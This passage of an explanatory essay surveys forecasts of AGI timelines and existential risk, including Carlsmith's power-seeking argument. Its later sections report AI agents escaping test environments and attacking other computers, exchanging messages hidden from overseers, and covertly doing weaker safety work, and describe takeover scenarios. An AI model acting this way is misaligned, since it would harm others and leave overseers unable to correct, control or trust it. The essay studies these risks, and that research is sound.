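The same problem affects a February 2026 survey of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. Fifty-nine of them agreed to have their answers published. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used it that way.

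Respondents' median dates were 2030 for a 25% chance of AGI and 2033 for a 50% chance, which implies a probability of somewhat more than 50% before 2035. The 50% dates ranged from 2027 to 2045, and 73% of respondents put theirs before the end of 2035. Some respondents said they gave later dates because of robots, and one would have answered one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

Respondents' median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not only AI. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the probability of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another did not count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence. The 25% is therefore only a rough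 guide to the risk of existential catastrophe.

Critics objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a particular outlook. One estimated that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking on these risks, and another listed groups that might be missing, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. This bias probably affects the estimates of when AGI will arrive as well as the estimates of risk, since someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to spend a career on AI safety. Another objection was that attendees had read memos promoting certain views, though this mainly concerned the survey's questions about where to direct resources.

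An organiser accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects for people who worry about it. He or she doubted that the memos had much influence, because many attendees had probably answered before reading them. That answers the complaint about the memos but not the larger one about selection. The survey is decent evidence of what this community thinks, but the community formed around the belief that the risk is high.

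The gap between the 2047 and 2033 estimates has at least three possible causes: a lower threshold (90% of roles instead of every task), 28 months of progress, and different respondents. The surveys don't show how much each contributed. Different respondents are the most likely explanation for the gap in risk estimates, because the researchers' median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though AI improved in between.

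Repeating a question in the same words avoids some of this confusion. The researchers' 50% date for all tasks moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then to 2047 in the next 14 months. Over those 14 months, the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier, but the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved by an average of one year. The direction of the change is credible, but the distant dates seem to change much more than respondents' expectations for specific abilities. AI Impacts asked its questions again in 2024 and, in October 2025, described the results as coming soon. None appear on its blog, so how far researchers have moved since 2023 remains unknown.

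## Expert panels, forecasting tournaments and markets

The researchers in these surveys earned nothing for being right and had nobody to debate with. Organisers of panels and tournaments try to improve on this by choosing people for their expertise or forecasting record, rewarding accuracy, encouraging debate and sometimes asking the same people the same question months later. Many of the participants are superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier tournaments at predicting political events, mostly less than two years ahead.

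Organisers of forecasting tournaments can't easily reward accuracy about the year 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and there are few good early signs of how things will turn out. They propose also scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's judgements. Organisers can check these predictions within weeks, but forecasters who predict each other perfectly can still be wrong about AI.

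### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to put both groups in teams competing for money, so that they would combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction and their forecasts would converge. The Institute also paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other people's forecasts well.

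The groups did not converge. Their median estimates for 2100 were as follows.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

In percentage points, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. The superforecasters' estimate partly reflects doubt about whether advanced AI will arrive. When they assumed that it would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, though the new estimate was still very low.

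The experts were not typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The format may have made it harder for participants to persuade each other. Participants who commented on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* described teams of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, and replies that could take more than a week.

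In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest another explanation, that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because nobody could prove them wrong for decades. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. But this would also fit a sincere belief that AI will seem fairly harmless until it becomes very capable. The Institute found that the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower risks. That is weak evidence for the lower figures, because people can guess a typical opinion more easily if they hold it themselves.

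The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the questions that had answers by mid-2025.

### Looking for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all experts in the field, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, writing and talking to the other side, and the median worried participant spent 31.

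In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their estimates changed for reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

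The groups hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. If only AI of that kind could cause the catastrophe, we can divide each group's probability of catastrophe by its probability that such AI arrives. The risk if it arrives is then about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, so almost all of the disagreement is about what happens after arrival.

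Much of the disagreement between the two groups concerns speed. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics thought that a long tail of tasks might still need humans, that killing everyone would remain difficult and that society would respond to danger. The concerned group started from the comparison with humans and large animals, which also gave Freitas-Groff his highest estimates.

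The participants then looked for cruxes, events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is so hard. Suppose the concerned group gives the finding an 80% chance and puts the risk of catastrophe at 24% if it comes and 4% if it doesn't, an average of 20%. The sceptics' estimate stays near zero either way. The gap would therefore widen to 24 points with the finding and shrink to 4 without it. If the sceptics also give the finding an 80% chance, both groups should expect an average gap of 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 4 = 20 points, the same as now. They can expect the gap to shrink only if they disagree about how likely the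 finding is. In the earlier tournament, though, the most and least worried participants agreed surprisingly well about 45 shorter-term indicators.

The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with several logical steps. One commenter on the study thought this was unavoidable, since people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it. That is a reasonable point, but the superforecasters earned those records on short-term questions, where assuming that the world changes slowly usually works well. The two groups disagree, among other things, about whether that assumption holds for AI.

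### Which events would change a forecast

In *Conditional Trees*, another of the Institute's projects, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better cruxes. They began by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. Sometimes they did this assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

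Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of extinction if the event did or did not happen. A question scored highly if its answer was likely to change their estimate of extinction risk a lot, so an event that would be shocking but almost certainly won't happen scored low. The scores below are percentages of the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction.

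| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Does AI cause deaths on a large scale, with an ineffective response? | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems deprive many people in a country of basic rights or services? | 3.55% |
| How much revenue does deep learning earn? | 1.68% |
| Do developers have to disable an AI that is seeking power? | 1.59% |
| Best-scoring popular question from a forecasting platform | 0.28% |
| When does machine intelligence match human intelligence? (platform question) | 0.14% |

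As defined, the second event would happen if, for example, AI systems kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030.

Among questions that will be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting platforms. The low score for human-level intelligence suggests that learning when such AI would arrive would barely change these superforecasters' estimate of extinction. But only eight people gave scores, and they were relatively sceptical about the risk. The experts, whose average estimate of extinction was 17%, found questions about alignment more informative than the superforecasters did. Even the best question was only about a sixteenth as valuable as knowing whether extinction will happen, so people who disagree about extinction today may still disagree after most of these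 questions have been answered.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the Institute has also run a standing panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys meant to track what each group believes about AI and why. Computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry gave similar answers in the first three waves. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, not much more than chance would produce.

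The estimate of about 20% for AGI by 2039 comes from the eighth wave, in April and May 2026. Multiplying medians can produce a large error. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 95%, 80% and 40% for AGI this century, and 50%, 10% and 25% for its arrival by 2039 if it does come this century. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. Multiplying each expert's own two figures instead gives 47.5%, 8% and 10%, with a median of 10%.

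With that caution, the panel's answers also imply a probability of roughly 13% that AGI arrives before 2035, if the probability builds up evenly from mid-2026 to the end of 2039. The figure is lower if the early years are less likely than the later ones. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers as experts, with a median year of 2047 instead of 2050, again assuming that AGI comes this century.

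The experts' 35% probability of an impact at least as large as agriculture's by 2040 combines 24% for an impact at that level and 11% for one at the level of the rise of humans. The superforecasters' total was about 32%. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked the panel this question nine months earlier, so it could compare the same people's answers. Their forecasts changed little, although AI improved quickly in those months. On the ten-level scale, the average expert's forecast rose by 0.20 and the average superforecaster's by 0.39, and three quarters of participants moved by no more than one level.

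The panel's short-term forecasts have tended to underestimate progress. In April and May, the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured one of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. In late 2025, AI benchmark scores also beat most forecasters' short-term expectations, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd (2026) finds in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters underestimated progress even more than experts did.

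In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

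| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Of the panel's estimates, the 10% is the closest to the probability of a bad outcome given early arrival. It includes disasters from which humanity would recover but excludes a takeover that most people survive. The experts also gave about a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. AI could therefore do lasting political damage in futures that count as safe in this table.

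Both waves took place months before METR's November assessment of Anthropic. That assessment matters less for the rapid-progress figures, because they are already conditional on AI advancing quickly.

### Forecasting what the panel will say

Nobody can measure objectively whether AI progress has been "rapid", so the Institute lets the panel decide. In the first wave, it described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of that year, that each description best matched what had happened. The experts' average for rapid progress was 23%, which the Institute reported as a 23% chance that progress would be rapid.

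Bouchard (2025) objects in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who thinks 30% of the panel will choose a scenario should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that. Bouchard compares this to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a volcano has erupted. The true answer will be close to 0% or 100%, whatever the chance of an eruption.

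The Institute's method works better for volcanoes than this suggests. If it rewards forecasters for minimising the squared error, the best answer is the average of the possible results. With a 51% chance of eruption and unanimous volcanologists, that average is 51%. The trouble comes when the panel may be divided. Let q be the probability of rapid progress, a the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share who would choose it if it did not. The expected share is

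q × a + (1 − q) × b

If a is 90% and b is 5%, an answer of 23% implies that q is about 21%. If a is 80% and b is 20%, the same answer implies that q is only 5%. People may also have misread the question and given their own probability, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 21%, or higher.

Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the method, saying it lets the Institute reward accuracy on questions without an objective answer. By December 2025, after further criticism from titotal, the Institute had corrected the report. In the corrected version, 23% is the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The eighth wave's question about AGI avoids this problem, because panellists gave the probability that a majority would agree AGI exists. The answer still depends on how the future panel interprets the definition.

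Bouchard also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option, because it included household robots that make coffee and AI that can do half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs. Starting from such a scenario could make fast progress seem normal. Murphy replied that panellists who expected even slower progress could still choose it as the "best match", and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Both objections concern one of the 18 questions, but it was the first wave's most direct question about how fast AI will improve.

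### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part into a running estimate. Forecasters can revise their answers at any time, so its estimates can react to news faster than a panel's. After his 2023 forecasting contest, Scott Alexander singled out Metaculus as one of the few strong performers. A commenter on the persuasion tournament noted that Metaculus and other forecasters on Alexander's list gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but warned that the sample was tiny.

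According to Bouchard, its median date for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032 as of December 2025. If transformative AI is defined to include physical work, that date would leave less than three years for robots to move from housework to harder jobs before 2035. The forecast is of little use for definitions that cover only cognitive work.

### Interest rates

Investors have much more money at stake than any forecaster on a panel. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, should rise if markets expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract savings. A standard formula for this is

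r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. ρ combines impatience with the yearly chance of death. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and consumption grows by 1% a year, the interest rate is 2%. Growth of 19% a year would raise it to 20%. A yearly extinction risk of 18% would have about the same effect, so we can use interest rates to infer whether investors expect transformative AI, but not whether they expect a good outcome. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that the low long-term rates at the time were evidence against short timelines.

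But investors can take transformative AI seriously without interest rates rising dramatically. Suppose they see a 35% chance that the real rate will jump from 2% to 20% at the start of 2035, and otherwise expect it to stay at 2%. A promise of $1 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, is worth 55 cents today if the rate stays at 2% and less than 2 cents if it jumps. The price is the weighted average, 0.65 × 55 + 0.35 × 1.5, or about 36 cents. That corresponds to an interest rate of 3.4%, only 1.4 percentage points higher than if investors saw no chance of a jump. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds rose by more than that between 2021 and 2023, while the central bank was fighting inflation. Low rates are strong evidence against investors being nearly certain of explosive growth, but much weaker evidence against their seeing a substantial chance of it.

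Another reply is that most investors may never have thought seriously about transformative AI. Those who have could in principle profit by betting that long-term bond prices will fall, and such bets would push interest rates up. But the bet pays off only when other investors change their minds, which might take years, and the profit would be useless if humanity died out. The formula also assumes that people expect to share in the growth. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI while its owners get rich have a reason to save more, which would push rates down.

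## Estimating the risk of catastrophe step by step

When people disagree about the overall risk of catastrophe, asking them for the probability of each step towards it makes the source of the disagreement easier to find. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, multiplying them gives an overall probability. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021).

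### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith worries about AI that has the wrong goals and is good at pursuing them. Power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI that makes plans has a reason to gain it and to stop people from taking it back. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking AI would also resist the people trying to stop it. Some philosophers dispute the claim that AIs with many different goals would seek power, and think the mathematical theorems behind it prove too little to support this argument.

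The AI he has in mind beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could do with power over people. Each premise in the table assumes all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: by 2070, people can build such AI at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
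| Incentives: they have strong reasons to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: AI that avoids improper power-seeking is much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks worth deploying | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures: deployed AI seeks power and causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
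| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith expected strong incentives to build AI that can plan and is aware of the world, because these abilities help with so many tasks. His main doubt was that companies might get most work done with collections of specialised systems that don't together form a planning agent. That doubt is weaker now that companies sell AI agents on a large scale.

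He found the alignment premise harder to judge. It seemed very difficult to him to build an AI that would never seek power improperly in any situation. But developers only need one that behaves properly in the situations it meets, under whatever monitoring and limits they impose, and training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. The premise also requires misaligned AI to look worth deploying. The AI might pretend to be aligned, or a company under competitive pressure might knowingly take the risk.

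A trillion dollars is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. Carlsmith thought people might avoid that much damage because smaller failures, or "warning shots", would alert them first, and because companies have strong reasons to avoid such expensive mistakes. He gave only 40% to disempowerment because a trillion dollars of damage is still far from a total loss of control. He had not thought much about the final 95% estimate.

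The six figures multiply to about 5%. Dividing by 0.65, the probability that such AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070, gives a risk of about 8% if that happens. Taking the incentives as given too raises the figure to about 10%. These figures aren't specific to arrival before 2035. Early arrival would raise the risk by leaving less time to work on alignment and more years before 2070 for something to go wrong.

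The estimate covers only AI that seeks power against its developers' wishes, so it leaves out, for example, people who use obedient AI to seize power. Carlsmith also called his numbers unstable. His central estimate varied from 1% to 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. Using low values for every premise gave about 1%, and using high values gave about 40%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. If his 65% estimate for timing stayed the same, this implies a risk above 15% once such AI is possible. In November 2025 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its models. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic. He still gave a double-digit chance that frontier AI could destroy or disempower humanity.

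### Where other people's numbers differ

Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review the argument, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) lists twelve whose comments Carlsmith could publish. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports that the median probability implied by the reviewers' answers was about 9%. A few reviewers were reluctant to divide the problem into the six premises and did not give a full set of answers. Rohin Shah, who wrote up the argument for the Alignment Newsletter, filled in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%.

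Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters about the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports their median estimates from May 2023. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI risk, gave quick estimates at the other extreme in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

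| Premise | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 40% | 90% |
| High-impact failures | 25% | 65% | 95% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 0.2% | 5% | 69% |
| Product without timelines | 0.3% | 8% | 81% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment, and their first three figures multiply to twice his. They were far more optimistic about what would happen next, with their last three figures multiplying to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. The largest difference is over disempowerment, where they seem to expect that people would bring misaligned AI under control after it had done serious damage. Their 40% for the catastrophe premise is partly a judgement about values, since it depends on how good a future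 run by AI could be. Replacing it with Carlsmith's 95% raises the product of all six figures only to 0.5%.

When Good Judgment asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, the superforecasters' median was 1%, about five times the product of their separate estimates for the premises. They also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI exists by 2070. The extra 130 years may explain much of the increase, but this question also covers routes to catastrophe that the six premises exclude.

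Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little in response. The superforecasters' written arguments hardly changed his mind, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such long-term questions. But he would have become more confident if their numbers had been higher than his, so he accepted that their lower numbers should make him somewhat less confident.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

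Soares objects that the method itself produces low answers. He argues that people who want to sound reasonable avoid extreme probabilities and give about 50% to anything uncertain. Multiplying n such probabilities gives about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, or 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those two figures.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this error the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example is from 2015, when Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. But a candidate who survives the first two stages is probably a better campaigner than people thought, so the chances at later stages should have been much higher than 50%.

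A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that misaligned AI is either easy or hard to detect and correct, with equal probability. Suppose also that each of four steps towards catastrophe has a 10% chance in the easy case and a 90% chance in the hard one. Taken alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying four of these gives 6%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 33%

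Each step that happens makes the hard case more likely, so someone who properly accounted for the earlier steps would give 50% for the first step, 82% for the second and about 90% for each later step.

Reluctance to give high numbers also lowers the estimate. A person whose evidence justifies 99% for each of six premises should conclude 94%. If they say 90% each time out of modesty, they get 53%. The product also leaves out catastrophes that happen even though one of the premises is false. For example, somebody might build dangerous AI out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release it by accident. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for such cases, and doubted that they made up close to half of the risk.

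The superforecasters' individual answers show that some people do have this problem. Most of the 21 gave an overall probability close to the product of their estimates for the six steps. But one whose estimates multiply to 0.4% put the overall risk at 15%, and another whose estimates multiply to less than 0.01% put it at 5%. These two may have been counting routes to catastrophe that the premises don't cover. If not, either their estimates for the steps or their totals badly misstate what they believe.

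A long chain does not have to give a low probability, though. The 2026 blog post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* lists eleven claims, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and "unaligned superintelligence will spare us", that must all be false for doom to occur. The blogger still gets 42%, which takes an average confidence of about 92% at each step that the claim is false. The blogger says several of the claims were never plausible, which is the kind of extreme judgement that Soares thinks people are too shy to make.

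There is also a bias in the other direction. Psychologists have found that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its own parts, because details make it easier to imagine. An account of how AI deceives its developers, spreads and takes over is such a story, and breaking it into steps helps people notice how much has to happen. Carlsmith felt that his own picture was "a very specific way things could go" and that such pictures of the future are usually wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

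Some claims do require many separate things to happen. In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith gives the example of a person who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Multiplying the probabilities is right in that case because the events are unrelated. The size of the error therefore depends on how closely the steps are connected. Carlsmith sees little connection between how soon AI arrives and how hard alignment is. But high-impact failures and disempowerment both depend on how hard misaligned AI is to detect and stop, and he told Soares that he was considering a higher figure for disempowerment for this reason. By his own reasoning, the original 5% was probably too low, but this correction alone would not bring it near 69%. Raising disempowerment from 40% to 95% raises the overall estimate to only 12%.

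Carlsmith also tried a shorter argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These again multiply to about 5%. As he says, the agreement is only weakly reassuring, because he was already used to the six-premise numbers.

### Chains that end in success

The result also depends on whether the steps being multiplied are conditions for catastrophe or for survival. Soares suggests that humanity's survival until 2070 might require all three of the following: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research community that handles alignment competently. Someone trying to sound reasonable might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares chose these numbers, which are not his own estimates, to show that equally moderate-sounding answers can imply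 that catastrophe is likely.

Both calculations assume too much about what happens when the chain breaks. Multiplying Carlsmith's premises gives no risk at all to worlds in which one of them is false. Multiplying Soares's requirements gives no hope to worlds in which one is missing. Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with researchers who were not very competent but faced an easy problem. If s is the chance of survival when at least one requirement is missing, and humanity always survives when it has all three, then

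P(survival) = 0.225 + 0.775 × s

If s is 50%, the chance of survival is 61%. Matching Carlsmith's 5% risk would require an s of about 94%. Anyone who accepts both the 5% and the three moderate-sounding figures must believe that humanity would almost always survive even if time was short, the problem was hard or the researchers were careless. People may find that belief easier to judge than six conditional probabilities.

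Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks Carlsmith's framing leads people to ask how humanity might avoid catastrophe, when they should ask how it could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. In Carlsmith's calculation, a world that avoids disaster until 2070 counts as a success, even if it still can't align its AI and may only have been lucky so far.

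### A network of assumptions

The MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model with about 150 elements, described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. Users set a probability for each premise or choose a reviewer's answers, and see how the final risk changes. They can also enter broader considerations, such as the comparison of AI to a second intelligent species, and decide how much weight to give these relative to the step-by-step argument.

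The model also represents disagreement among the reviewers by fitting a distribution to their answers. This lets it average over uncertain steps instead of using one figure for each. According to the resulting curve, about 10% of experts would put the risk of catastrophe above 17%, and about 5% would put it above 27%.

The model's makers hope that sharing it will help people with opposing views argue about specific assumptions. They had seen a model help 20 of 22 organisations agree on what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. This approach is less promising for AI risk because engineers can study an existing platform, but nobody can yet measure how a superhuman AI would behave. Each side can therefore keep entering the numbers it started with.

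The weights given to different forecasts can affect an estimate more than the steps in the argument. The blogger with the eleven claims distrusted their own 42% and gave 60% of the weight to superforecasters, whose median estimate in mid-2026 was a 0.88% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. This gave a weighted average of 17%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights would give about 5%. A year earlier the blogger had reached 3.4% from nearly the same chain, so most of the rise to 17% came from a change of method and only about two percentage points came from new evidence about AI.

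### What AI behaviour implies about alignment

Researchers can now observe capable AI agents at work, which nobody could do when Carlsmith wrote his report. This helps most with the alignment premise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) splits the question into narrower claims that experiments can test, for instance that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or deployment, and that some misaligned ones will seek power to achieve their goals.

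A finding supports the view that alignment is hard only if it is more likely when alignment is hard than when it is tractable. The ratio of the two likelihoods is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by it:

new odds = old odds × P(finding | hard) / P(finding | tractable)

In 2026, agents in evaluations broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* also mentions AI systems that exchanged messages hidden from human overseers, and that took actions they admitted were wrong. If alignment is hard, incidents like these were almost certain. But they were fairly likely even if it is not, because training that rewards high scores also rewards cheating until developers learn to prevent it. The likelihood ratio is therefore modest, although the incidents were serious.

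In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. This is more worrying for the alignment premise, which requires misaligned AI to look good enough to deploy, because hidden underperformance is hard to notice. But the model seems to have had ethical doubts about some of the work, so it may have been acting on values its developers had partly intended, though in a way they did not want, which would be less alarming.

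Anthropic's results from alignment training are mixed. Teaching a model to give good ethical advice improved the model's own behaviour in quite different situations, which would be surprising if alignment were nearly impossible. But training often changes behaviour only in situations close to the training examples, which is a bad sign for AI that will face circumstances its developers never tested.

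The table gives illustrative likelihoods for the three findings. All the numbers are invented.

| Finding | Likelihood if alignment is hard | Likelihood if it is tractable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct by agents in evaluations | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Covertly weaker work on safety tasks | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Alignment training that carries over only sometimes | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |

If the findings are independent, the ratios multiply to 3.6. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty is odds of 2 to 3, or 0.67. Multiplying by 3.6 gives odds of 2.4, a probability of 71%.

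The findings probably aren't independent, because training that rewards measurable success may have caused both the misconduct and the hidden underperformance. With a combined ratio of 2 instead of 3.6, the probability rises only to 57%. If the other figures stay the same and the incentives are settled, the overall risk given such AI rises from 10% to 14% with a ratio of 2, or to 17% with a ratio of 3.6.

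Alarming cases are also more likely to make the news. People use AI for enormous numbers of tasks without any sign that it is seeking power, and the calculation has to include those too. They are good evidence against AI that seeks power carelessly, but weak evidence against AI that behaves well until it can succeed in taking power. Carlsmith warns that misaligned AI might keep behaving well long after its developers deploy it.

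The same incidents may have made disempowerment less likely, because they gave people a warning. The blogger became more optimistic during 2026, and now gives a 30% chance that people would identify a misaligned AGI and stop it from taking over. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have since called for government action to pace development. If such warnings cut Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment from 40% to 30%, the 17% above falls to 13%.

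Soares expects people to fail to act on warnings. His example is the coronavirus pandemic, which cost around $10 trillion but which he predicted would not even lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this fairly convincing, but answered that much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had strongly affected nuclear power. He thinks that an AI that killed 50 million people would provoke research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares agrees that such a disaster might be enough, but doubts that one will happen, since an AI able to kill 50 million people could probably kill everyone.

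New evidence of this sort may affect the two sides differently. In the 2023 project that brought worried experts and sceptics together, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the worried group was most likely to change its mind over questions about alignment research, and the sceptics over questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. The attacks of 2026 should therefore matter more to sceptics than to people who expected them, while the results from alignment training should matter more to the worried group.

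### Takeover and the number of deaths

Some researchers estimate the chance of takeover directly. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in 2026 that he put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. This figure allows for the possibility that powerful AI does not arrive in that time. If he thinks its arrival has an 80% chance, and takeover requires it, the risk given arrival is about 44%. That is several times the risk calculated from Carlsmith's premises, even with the updated alignment figure, and Shlegeris did not break his estimate into steps that would show why.

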